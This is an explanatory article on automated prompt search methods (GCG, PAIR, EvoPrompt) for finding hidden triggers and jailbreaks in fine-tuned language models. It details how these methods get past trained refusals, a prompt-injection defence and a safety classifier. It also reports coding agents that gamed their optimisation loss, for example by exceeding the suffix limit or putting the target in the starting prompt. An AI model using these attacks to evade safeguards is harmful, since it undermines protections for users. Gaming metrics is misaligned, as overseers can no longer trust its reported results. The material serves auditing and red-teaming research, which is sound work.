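# Automated prompt search for eliciting fine-tuned behaviours: GCG, PAIR and EvoPrompt

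## The search problem: trained behaviours, prompts and scores

Automated prompt search uses an algorithm to find inputs that make a language model respond in a chosen way. The algorithm proposes a prompt, scores the result and uses the score to pick the next prompt. Three methods from 2023 differ in how they pick the next prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) replaces single tokens (words or word fragments) using gradients computed from the model's weights. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) has a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and try again. EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts and has a language model recombine and alter the better ones.

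GCG and PAIR were designed to find jailbreaks, and EvoPrompt to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks. All three also suit someone who suspects that training has given a model a behaviour that normal testing does not show.

### Why a trained behaviour may appear only on some inputs

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example conversations or the model's own responses with a reward attached. A *fine-tuned behaviour* is a way of responding that the model acquired during fine-tuning, whether or not anyone intended it. The *original model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study.

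Fine-tuning does not by itself make a behaviour general. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on a few thousand conversations. In half of them, the user's message contains the phrase "on a clear morning" and the reply mentions a bird. The other half have neither the phrase nor the bird. Training raises the probability of each example reply given its own prompt, so a model that always or never mentioned birds would do badly on half the data. To fit all of it, the model has to mention a bird when the phrase occurs and not otherwise. The phrase is the *trigger*, the input feature that the behaviour was trained to depend on. Anyone who talks to this model about tax returns will probably notice nothing unusual. Mentioning birds is therefore a *hidden behaviour*, one that ordinary test prompts do not show.

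Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built models on this pattern in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. In one case, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, to leave out obvious safety warnings when the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) said that nobody reviewed the responses. The model gave the warnings when the system prompt said that there was a review. The paired system prompts in the training data differed only in the clause about review. The researchers also added examples with a generic system prompt or none, always with replies that included the warnings, so that the model would give them by default.

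A *model organism* is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Kane and colleagues tried ten simple attacks on five model organisms, each paired with a *control model*, a similar model believed not to have the behaviour. The controls were trained on the same user messages, but always with the proper reply. The attacks elicited the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in organisms and controls, so a tester using only those attacks would have had no grounds for suspecting one model over the other.

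Conditional behaviours also arise by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it. A trained behaviour can therefore extend beyond its intended condition, and a search may find inputs that elicit it without containing the trigger. In the bird model, for example, "at first light" might sometimes elicit the behaviour.

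### Three tasks that use the same tools

A tester who suspects the bird model but does not know the phrase wants to find what triggers the behaviour. The *target model* is the model whose prompts the tester is searching, here the fine-tuned one. The *target behaviour* is what the search tries to bring out, here a mention of a bird. A good result is the phrase itself, or something close enough to point to it. "What is your favourite songbird?" is a useless result because it would make any chat model mention a bird.

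Another task is to make the original model act like the fine-tuned one using only a prompt. An explicit instruction to mention a bird whenever the user writes "on a clear morning" is acceptable here because there is no hidden behaviour to uncover. Success matters for what it implies about the fine-tuning. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) argued that because a prompt changes no weights, performance under a prompt gives a lower bound on what the model already knows. Their automatically found prompts got RoBERTa, a pretrained model, to 91.4% accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt and 96.7% for fine-tuning. EvoPrompt is the closest of the three methods to this task, but Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted better scores on jobs such as classification and summarisation and had no particular fine-tuned model to match.

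GCG and PAIR come from a third line of work, which aims to overcome trained refusals. Developers fine-tune chat models to decline certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to find jailbreaks, and *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR for the same purpose. As a harmless example, a model could be fine-tuned to decline all questions about birds, and the search would look for a prompt that gets it to describe a robin.

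In that last case the fine-tuned behaviour is the refusal, and the search tries to bring out something that fine-tuning suppressed. A search for a trigger instead tries to bring out a behaviour that fine-tuning added. The best-known success rates for GCG and PAIR come from tests of getting past refusals. Many unrelated prompts can do that, whereas a planted behaviour may depend on one phrase. A high success rate on jailbreaks is therefore rather weak evidence that a method will recover a trigger.

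### The search in symbols

Write a prompt as a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, each from a fixed vocabulary, and a response as $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$. The target model $m$ produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$p_m(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_m(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, give a general statement of the problem. Choose a score $\phi(x, y)$ that is high when a prompt and response together show the target behaviour, then solve

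$$\max_{x,\,y} \ \phi(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y = f_m(x),$$

where $f_m(x)$ is the response that the model gives when it takes the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). The score covers the prompt as well as the response, which is more useful than it may look. For the bird model, $\phi$ can include one term for a bird in the response and another for the absence of bird words in the prompt, so that questions about songbirds no longer get full marks.

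Chao and colleagues use a yes-or-no score and stop at the first prompt that gets a yes. Guo and colleagues average the score over a set of development examples, because a prompt for sentiment classification has to work on reviews in general. One success may be enough for someone looking for a trigger, but someone trying to reproduce a fine-tuned model with a prompt needs the average.

**The exact-string objective.** The simplest score fixes a target string $y^*$ in advance, say "A robin was singing", and looks for the prompt that makes it most probable:

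$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \log p_m(y^* \mid x).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum of terms, one for each token of the string. Partial progress improves the score, so a prompt that raises the probability of the string from one in a billion to one in a million scores better even if the visible response stays the same. A searcher with access to the weights can also compute gradients of this quantity. Jones and colleagues note that greedy decoding must return the string once its probability reaches 0.5. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so every token in the string then has a probability of at least 0.5 and, ties aside, is the most likely token at its position. In practice, they often got the string at much lower probabilities.

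One weakness is the fixed wording. If the fine-tuned model is more likely to mention a heron by the water, a prompt containing the true trigger may barely raise the probability of "A robin was singing". Zou and colleagues object to using a complete answer as the target for a similar reason, because a request has many acceptable answers and the model may find others more probable. They fix only an opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is a fact about robins". This relies on the model continuing as it began. Fixing just the first word would be too loose, since a prompt that told the model to ignore the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely.

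The other weakness, which is worse for anyone studying fine-tuning, is that a prompt can score well without having anything to do with the fine-tuning. "Repeat after me: a robin was singing" gets an excellent score on almost any model that follows instructions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write eliciting prompts, and some of their training runs settled on this trick. After they added terms to the objective that favour variety and fluent text, the prompts used other strategies, such as a passage that the target string naturally continues. The added variety still does not identify which of the resulting prompts, if any, are related to the fine-tuning.

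**The rubric objective.** The alternative is to describe the behaviour and have a judge score the response. A *judge* is a model or rule that decides whether a response shows the target behaviour, or how strongly; a script with a list of bird names would qualify. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the rubric is a question $R$ ("Does the response mention a bird?") with a wanted answer $a$ ("Yes"), and the score is the probability that a judge model $v$ gives to that answer:

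$$\max_x \ \log p_v(a \mid R, y), \qquad y = f_m(x).$$

Now the heron counts as much as the robin. The price is a loss of guidance. The response is a series of discrete choices, and a gradient does not pass through the choice of the most probable token. If none of the prompts tried so far has produced a bird, they all score about equally badly and the search has little to go on. Jones and colleagues deal with this by treating the response as something to search for as well, and maximise

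$$\phi(x, y) + \lambda \log p_m(y \mid x),$$

in which $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to making the response likely. Li and colleagues split the work in two, finding a response that satisfies the rubric and then a prompt that produces that response. In early experiments they had optimised prompts directly on the judge's score, and this did significantly worse. So a rubric search may well have a string search inside it.

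The search can also exploit the judge's mistakes when a rubric is used. If a judge looking for mentions of birds accepts any use of the word "crane", the search will eventually find a response about construction cranes that passes. In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of unexpected behaviours in open-weight models, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report that automated search often exploited gaps in their rubrics, and they revised each rubric over several rounds of human labelling.

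Both objectives score only the response, so they don't distinguish a mention of a robin caused by a planted trigger from one caused by a plain request. To tell these apart, the tester has to give the same prompt to a control model, often the original model before fine-tuning. A prompt beginning "Repeat after me" can produce the robin in both models, while the trigger "On a clear morning" produces it only in the fine-tuned one.

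### The size of the space

Exhaustive search is infeasible even for prompts of only 20 tokens, and longer prompts make it harder. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives $32{,}000^{20}$ possible 20-token prompts, or about $10^{90}$. A machine that tested a billion prompts a second would need around $10^{81}$ seconds to try them all, and fewer than $10^{18}$ seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

The number of prompts that work can also be enormous without making the search much easier. If "on a clear morning" takes four tokens, it can start at any of 17 positions in a 20-token prompt, and the other 16 tokens can be anything, which gives about $2 \times 10^{73}$ prompts containing the trigger. That is roughly one in $6 \times 10^{16}$ of all possible 20-token prompts, so randomly sampling tokens would almost never find one. This is what Jones and colleagues mean when they call the set of solutions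 sparse.

Changing one token at a time is more manageable but still takes a lot of computation. A 20-token prompt has close to 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in a single token, and scoring them all exactly would take a run of the model for each, just to complete one step of the search. Chao and colleagues allowed GCG about 256,000 evaluations for an entire search on one target behaviour. GCG uses gradients to choose a few replacements to test. PAIR and EvoPrompt avoid most of the space by having a language model write the candidates, so nearly all of them are readable text. This is likely to help when the trigger is a phrase like "on a clear morning", but unlikely to help when it consists of random characters.

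### Access, budgets and success rates

*White-box* access means access to the model's weights and gradients, and GCG needs it. With *black-box* access the tester sees only inputs and outputs, which is enough for PAIR and EvoPrompt and is the usual position of someone who reaches a commercial model through an API. (Some APIs also return token probabilities, which puts them somewhere in between.)

The *query budget* is the number of calls to the target model that a search may use. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 parallel conversations of up to three attempts each, for at most 90 queries. Their budget for GCG was 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 queries. The two counts measure somewhat different work, since a GCG evaluation computes the probability of a fixed string, while a PAIR query generates a whole response. PAIR also requires extra calls to the judge and to the *attacker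 model*, the language model that writes and revises the candidate prompts.

Responses also vary from call to call, because most chat systems sample their tokens. When Chowdhury and colleagues resampled responses to the prompts in their catalogue, some behaviours appeared consistently and others in only 1% of responses. At 1%, a tester who has the right prompt needs about 300 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A search that tries each candidate once will usually discard such a prompt.

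The *attack success rate* is the share of cases that the judge counts as successes, and its meaning depends on what the cases are. Chao and colleagues count target behaviours. Their 88% for PAIR on Vicuna, an open chat model, means that for 88 of 100 behaviours at least one of up to 90 prompts worked. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, count attempts. Of the half a million machine-written questions they put to a chatbot, 3.7% drew a reply that a classifier marked as offensive. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because anyone who put 90 random questions from that pool to the same chatbot would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one such reply.

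### From token swaps to the three methods

Gradient-based search began with text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) represented each character as a vector with a single 1 and took the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to that vector. Subtracting the gradient entry for the current character from the entry for a possible replacement estimates how much the swap would raise the loss, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible swap. In one example, changing a single letter changed the classifier's label for a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for token sequences that cause a chosen prediction when added to any input in a data set. They called these sequences triggers, although nobody had trained the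 models to depend on them. Shin and colleagues used the technique to draw out knowledge with AutoPrompt, which shortlists replacement tokens by gradient and then scores the shortlist exactly. Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt that considers replacements at every position in each step instead of at one position chosen beforehand.

The other line of work began with red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions, a second answer them and a classifier mark the answers. They wanted well-formed questions that users might ask, which gradient search seldom produces. When they trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but it mostly repeated one successful approach, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".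 PAIR adds each failed prompt, with the reply and the score, to the attacker model's conversation instead of changing the model's weights. EvoPrompt draws on evolutionary algorithms, a much older family of optimisation methods that need no gradients. Conventional versions alter the elements of a sequence independently, which tends to garble a sentence, so Guo and colleagues used a language model for that step to keep the new prompts readable.

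## GCG: replacing tokens with the help of gradients

GCG starts from an arbitrary string, usually a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token per step for several hundred steps. At each step, it uses a gradient to narrow the roughly 640,000 possible edits of a 20-token string to a few thousand, then scores a random sample of those with the target model.

### One step of the algorithm

The input to the chat model fine-tuned to decline questions about birds consists of a system prompt, the user's request ("Tell me about robins"), 20 adjustable tokens and the formatting that marks the start of the reply. GCG changes only the adjustable tokens, usually called the suffix because they follow the request. They can also be placed elsewhere. When Zou and colleagues wanted a model to output an exact string, they made the adjustable tokens the whole user message, and someone looking for an unknown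 trigger could do the same.

The search minimises a loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_m(y^* \mid x),$$

where $y^*$ is the target opening, here "Sure, here is a fact about robins". This is the exact-string objective with its sign reversed. To score a prompt, the searcher feeds in the prompt and the target together, and a single forward pass gives the probability of each target token after the ones before it.

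Each step then runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjustable tokens. A language model begins by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. Looking up row $v$ of the embedding matrix $W$ gives the same result as multiplying $W$ by a one-hot vector (a single 1, in place $v$), as in HotFlip, and a multiplication has a gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the entry for token $v$ is $G_{i,v} = g_i \cdot W_v$. One backward pass yields this number for every token in the vocabulary at every adjustable position.
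2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries. Zou and colleagues used $k = 256$, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps for 20 positions.
3. Draw a batch of $B = 512$ swaps. For each one, pick a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the exact loss of each of the 512 resulting prompts.
5. Adopt the prompt with the lowest loss and go back to the first step.

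The choice in the last step is greedy because it is based only on the current batch. The algorithm picks the prompt with the lowest loss in that batch, even if all 512 are worse than the current prompt. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, so the searcher has to keep a record of the best prompt so far.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

A gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the input, and replacing a word is a large change. The loss after putting token $v$ at position $i$ is

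$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) = \mathcal{L}(x) + g_i \cdot (W_v - W_{x_i}) + \text{error}.$$

Only $g_i \cdot W_v$ in the middle term depends on the new token, so ranking tokens by $G_{i,v}$ is the same as ranking them by this linear estimate. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the estimate's error can become large when the new token's embedding is far from the old one's. The loss may not keep falling at the same rate all the way from "evening" to "morning".

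They measured how bad the estimate is. At ten points during a run with a one-token suffix, they took the 64 tokens the gradient ranked highest and compared that ranking with the ranking by actual loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Penalising tokens for their distance from the current one raised it to 0.285.

The test compares only tokens already on the shortlist, so it leaves open whether the shortlist is better than the rest of the vocabulary. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) give some evidence in *ADAPT* that it is. They used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. (The features were directions in the model's activations, identified by a second network called a sparse autoencoder.) For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier runs and tried new swaps. When they drew tokens at random from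 the whole vocabulary, the ones with better gradient entries were more often improvements. Within a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, though, the improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, with the largest gains concentrated near the top. They also drew swaps from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, and many of the useful ones had poor gradient entries. Tokens at the bottom of the gradient ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting.

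So the gradient can rule out most of the vocabulary fairly well, but it ranks the remaining tokens poorly. GCG uses it mainly to make a shortlist, then samples replacements uniformly from that list and chooses among them by exact loss. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as compensation for inaccurate gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with an estimate from a trained predictor but still scores candidates by exact loss.

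### A worked step with invented numbers

Suppose a searcher wants the bird model to reply "A robin was singing" but doesn't know its trigger, "on a clear morning". To keep the example small, the search can change only the two words after "On a", and it chooses from a vocabulary of six words: *grey*, *clear*, *wet*, *evening*, *morning* and *table*. The current prompt, "On a grey evening", has a loss of 6.0, which means the model gives the target reply a probability of about 0.25%. All the numbers are invented.

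There are ten possible swaps, five at each position. With $k = 2$, the algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist two swaps per position, and with $B = 3$ it tests three of those four.

| Prompt after the swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet evening | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| On a grey morning | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| On a clear evening | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| On a grey table | 5.3 | not in the batch |

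"Wet" has the best gradient estimate, so a method that relied on the gradient alone would choose "On a wet evening", which would increase the loss. GCG computes the exact losses and adopts "On a grey morning" instead, raising the probability of the target to about 1.7%.

In the next step, the algorithm computes a new gradient at "On a grey morning". The old estimate for "clear" no longer applies because it was for "clear" next to "evening". If "clear" is shortlisted and drawn into the batch, the search finds the trigger on its second step. But it could miss the trigger, since three draws from four candidates sometimes leave a good swap untested. With the original settings, a batch covers at most a tenth of the shortlist.

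### What a run costs

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which required 256,000 exact evaluations of candidates. More than 99% of the computation went into these evaluations. Each step needs 512 forward passes to check its batch, while computing the gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because a backward pass is usually estimated to take about twice as much as a forward pass.

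On a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, a search of this size against Llama-2-7B took Li and colleagues 49 minutes per target behaviour. A hundred behaviours would take more than 80 hours. Cutting the batch to 64 brought the time down to 7 minutes and lowered the success score from 65.5% to 58.2%, which looks like a good bargain for anyone who has many behaviours to test. (Their score is the average of grades between 0 and 1 from two judge models, so it isn't strictly a share of successes.)

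### One suffix for many prompts and models

A suffix that works on one request may fail on others. To find a more general one, Zou and colleagues optimise a single suffix on several requests at once. At each step they compute a gradient for every request, scale down any longer than one unit so that no request dominates, and add the gradients up. They use the sum to make the shortlist, then choose the swap with the lowest total loss over all the requests. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

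Gradients can also be added across models if the models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Each gradient then has one entry per token of the same vocabulary. Zou and colleagues did this to look for suffixes that would also work on models outside the search.

The amount of computation grows with the number of requests. With 25 requests included from the first step, 500 steps would take 6.4 million evaluations, though adding requests gradually reduces the total.

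This version is probably more useful than the basic one for studying a planted behaviour. The phrase "on a clear morning" should make the model mention a bird whether the user then asks about tax returns or train times. A string that works before only one question is more likely to depend on something about that question. Optimising over 25 unrelated questions filters out many such strings, but not a plain instruction to mention a bird, which works with any question.

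### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on the open chat models Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one task, the model had to output an exact string it would normally avoid, and in the others it had to comply with requests it would normally decline. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt at the same batch size and number of steps. The figures are attack success rates, given as percentages of the strings or behaviours tested.

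| Task | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Llama-2: GCG | Llama-2: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, one search per string | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| One search per behaviour | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| One suffix for 25 behaviours | 100 | 96 | 88 | 36 |
| Same suffix on 100 new behaviours | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

GCG's gain over AutoPrompt from considering every position at each step is clearest in the results for exact strings. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous values and convert them to tokens, produced no exact strings.

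The shared suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes made for individual behaviours (88% against 56%), which is surprising because the shared search should be harder. The shared search uses more evaluations, and a suffix that has to work on 25 requests can't rely on the quirks of one. Either could explain the difference.

The rule for counting a success was loose by later standards. Zou and colleagues required a reasonable attempt at the behaviour and allowed for human judgement. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, describe the automatic check they adopted from Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". A nonsensical response without those phrases would therefore pass. The exact-string figures don't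 have this problem, because they only count outputs that match the target string.

These results are for models from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest. In the *Faster-GCG* experiments, which used judge models and the smaller batch of 64, GCG scored between 47.7% and 80.6% on five open models released from 2023 to 2026. Scores did not decline steadily with release date. Qwen3.5-4B, from February 2026, scored 77.9%, compared with 58.2% for Llama-2.

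### Where the search goes wrong

**Starting prompts and chance.** Because GCG draws its batches at random, two runs from the same starting prompt can end in different places. Cardoso and colleagues measured this spread on 50 features, deliberately including a disproportionate number of hard ones. For each feature, they ran GCG three times from a passage written by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens. They scored each result relative to the strongest activation known from a large body of ordinary text. The median range between runs with the same start was 0.20, which is a lot of variation to come from chance.

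The written passage led to a better result than the random tokens in 62% of comparisons. This advantage is fairly modest, given that the researchers had picked these two starts as the best and worst of six in an earlier benchmark. A sensible starting text helps, but several runs are still needed.

Their searches were also short, with 50 steps and 32 candidates per step, and runs of the original length might vary less. The 0.20 doesn't translate into a spread in success rates, because activating a feature is a different goal from forcing an output.

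ADAPT, the paper's own method, is designed to depend less on luck. It builds its starting prompts by beam search, which extends several promising texts a token at a time. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps separate groups of prompts so that one that scores well early can't displace all the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features, even though GCG's result was the best of six parallel prompts. GCG fell behind mostly on features in the model's later layers. Adding a penalty for unreadable text to GCG made the activations weaker and the prompts no easier for human raters to interpret. Searches that imitate a fine-tuned model also use this kind of penalty.

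**Local minima.** A search that changes one token at a time gets stuck when progress requires changing two. In the worked example, changing "grey evening" to "grey morning" lowered the loss, even though it produced only half of the trigger. Suppose instead that "grey evening" has a loss of 6.0, "grey morning" and "clear evening" both have a loss of 6.1, and "clear morning" has a loss of 0.3. Starting from "grey evening", either swap towards the trigger now raises the loss, so it looks useless. Testing all pairs of swaps is impractical in general, because a 20-token prompt has nearly 200 billion of them.

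How often planted triggers behave like this has to be tested, but there's reason to worry. Some training data contrast the trigger with near misses, as the paired system prompts of Kane and colleagues do, and this pushes the model to respond only to the complete condition.

GCG can miss the best prompt even in very simple settings, with a short prompt and a harmless goal. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from known random processes and looked for prompts that would produce, for example, correctly balanced brackets. Their alternative to GCG works out which of the possible processes a prompt would suggest to the model, and needs no gradients through the model itself. On one of the two processes, with six-token prompts, their methods clearly outperformed GCG on the bracket task, and the better variant found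 the best possible prompt in every run. With 50 tokens, GCG was competitive or better on that task, and it was also competitive on the other process.

A model can produce the target opening without showing the behaviour the searcher wants. For example, it may write "Sure, here is a fact about robins" and then explain that it doesn't discuss birds. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes contained a fairly readable instruction to restate the request with "Sure" in front. That instruction fits the loss, since following it produces the target opening, but a model could follow it exactly without answering the request.

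A prompt can also succeed despite a high loss. On Gemma-3-4B, Li and colleagues compared GCG with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that produces readable prompts. AutoDAN's average loss was 5.74, against 0.485 for GCG, so the model would almost never have begun with the target opening. AutoDAN's success score was nevertheless 71.8%, not far below GCG's 80.6%, because the model complied in its own words.

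The problem is worse for models that reason before they answer, because their responses don't begin with the answer. For Qwen3.5-4B in reasoning mode, the researchers changed the target to a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the usual opening. GCG's score dropped from 77.9% to 30.5%. The new target was harder to reach (a loss of 0.733 instead of 0.312), which may account for part of the drop.

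Targeting an affirmative opening makes sense for refusals because agreeing and declining usually differ in the first few words. A fine-tuned behaviour may appear later in the response. If the bird model answers a tax question normally and adds a remark about a heron at the end, no opening distinguishes it from any other model. The searcher then has to guess the wording of the remark or replace the plain GCG loss with a score on complete responses.

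### Optimisers designed by an AI system

Researchers have developed dozens of GCG variants to address its weaknesses, and in 2026 AI agents began developing new methods too. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) gave coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, the code of more than 30 published methods and a script that tested each new method within a fixed computing budget. The agent repeatedly studied the existing methods, wrote a new optimiser, tested it and saved the result. One run with Claude produced 124 versions.

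The task in that run was to make a model output a random sequence of tokens. This task is harmless and gives no advantage to tricks that work only on refusals. For the baselines, the researchers took 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 and removed any parts specific to jailbreaking. They automatically tuned the settings of 25 of these methods, with 100 trials each. The final comparison used new random targets and five models, two of which the agents had never worked with. The table gives the average loss per target token for a selection of methods and models.

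| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mean of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned (best baseline) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

A loss of 7.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.05% for each target token, and a loss of 0.27 to about 76%. This large improvement was on Qwen-2.5-7B, the model on which Claude developed the method. The improvement carried over to Llama-3-8B, which was new to the agents, but on Llama-2-7B version 82 did slightly worse than GCG with its default settings. An average over five models hides this difference, so a tester who cares about one particular model should probably try more than one optimiser.

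Tuning GCG's settings also helped a great deal, bringing its loss to 3.26, almost level with the 3.23 of the best untuned method. On this task, tuning the 2023 algorithm therefore helped about as much as switching to the best later method with default settings. Faster-GCG, which beat GCG in its own paper's jailbreak tests, had a loss of 10.65 on Qwen-2.5-7B, much worse than GCG's 7.62. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on the kind of target.

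Panfilov and colleagues then tried the new methods on two models built for security. Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. They tested whether an added suffix could make it print one fixed word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in 100% of cases, and the best tuned baseline in 82%. The agents had developed these methods entirely on random targets and unrelated models. The other model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, judges whether content is acceptable. The agents worked directly on this model, and their best method made it misjudge up to 80% of dangerous queries, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

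An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reported 100% for the new methods and 56% for the baselines on Meta-SecAlign, and 40% against at most 10% on the second model. Every score below 100% has since risen, and the lead on Meta-SecAlign has shrunk from 44 points to 18. *Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned baselines can exaggerate what a new method contributes.

They saw no fundamentally new algorithm in the agents' work. The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings. Version 82 builds on ADC, which gives each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary and gradually narrows it to a single token. PEZ and GBDA, which failed to produce any exact strings in 2023, take the same general approach. Separate runs with Claude and with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, arrived at essentially the same algorithm.

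The more original ideas were ways to escape local minima. One optimiser for the safeguard model keeps GCG's basic step but also tests combinations of the seven best swaps, so it can change several tokens at once. After the first tenth of its budget, it regularly replaces a few tokens of its best prompt at random and resumes the search from there. Both changes would help when "clear" and "morning" are useless separately.

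The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. In one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried different random seeds and started each search from the previous best suffix. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex, noticed that the prompt was longer than the target and put the target in the starting prompt. The resulting method had a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than version 82's. It uses the same trick as the "Repeat after me" solution, but here the agent designing the search found it. The researchers excluded this method from their main comparison, and on Meta-SecAlign it did worse than the best tuned baseline.

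## PAIR: an attacker model that revises its prompts

PAIR replaces GCG's token swaps with conversation. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which an attacker talks people into breaking rules.

### One round of the loop

The attacker model works in an ordinary chat. Its system prompt contains the goal, a suggested general strategy, a few examples and the required output format. For the chat model fine-tuned to decline questions about birds, the goal could be to get a description of a robin. Each round has four steps.

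1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of its previous attempt, followed by a new prompt.
2. The target model answers the new prompt. It sees none of the earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the prompt and the response together.
4. If the score counts as a success, the search returns the prompt and stops. Otherwise the prompt, response and score go into the attacker model's conversation, and the next round begins.

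In symbols, with $C_t$ for the attacker model's conversation after round $t$ and $p_a$ for the attacker model,

$$x^{(t)} \sim p_a(\cdot \mid C_{t-1}), \qquad y^{(t)} \sim p_m(\cdot \mid x^{(t)}), \qquad s_t = J(x^{(t)}, y^{(t)}),$$

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + \big(x^{(t)}, y^{(t)}, s_t\big).$$

The attacker model learns about the target model only from the text it rereads each round. If the target model replies that it doesn't discuss birds, the attacker model may conclude that the word "robin" revealed the topic and next ask about a small garden animal with a red breast. The attacker model writes this assessment before the new prompt, so the prompt can build on it.

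The target model, by contrast, starts afresh with each prompt, so a successful prompt works without the conversation that led to it. The tester can run it again later or give it to a control model.

### Streams, rounds and when to stop

A PAIR search runs $N$ of these conversations, called streams, for up to $K$ rounds each, so it makes at most $N \times K$ queries to the target model. The streams share no information. They differ because the attacker model samples its output at a high temperature and Chao and colleagues divided the streams among three strategies: role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority.

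With a fixed query budget, the searcher has to choose between running more streams and running more rounds in each stream. Chao and colleagues ran streams of up to 12 rounds against Vicuna and found that success was most likely on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They settled on 30 streams of three rounds each.

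That choice suits refusals, which many different prompts can overcome. Depth helps only if a failed reply hints at what to try next. Refusals often do, because they tend to include a reason. But when the bird model answers a question about tax returns normally, nothing in the answer suggests that a phrase about the morning would have changed it.

### The original experiments

The figures below come from the 2024 revision of the paper, which tested seven chat models on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and the judge was Llama Guard, an open classifier of unsafe content. Success rates are shares of behaviours, not of attempts.

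| Target model | Attack success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
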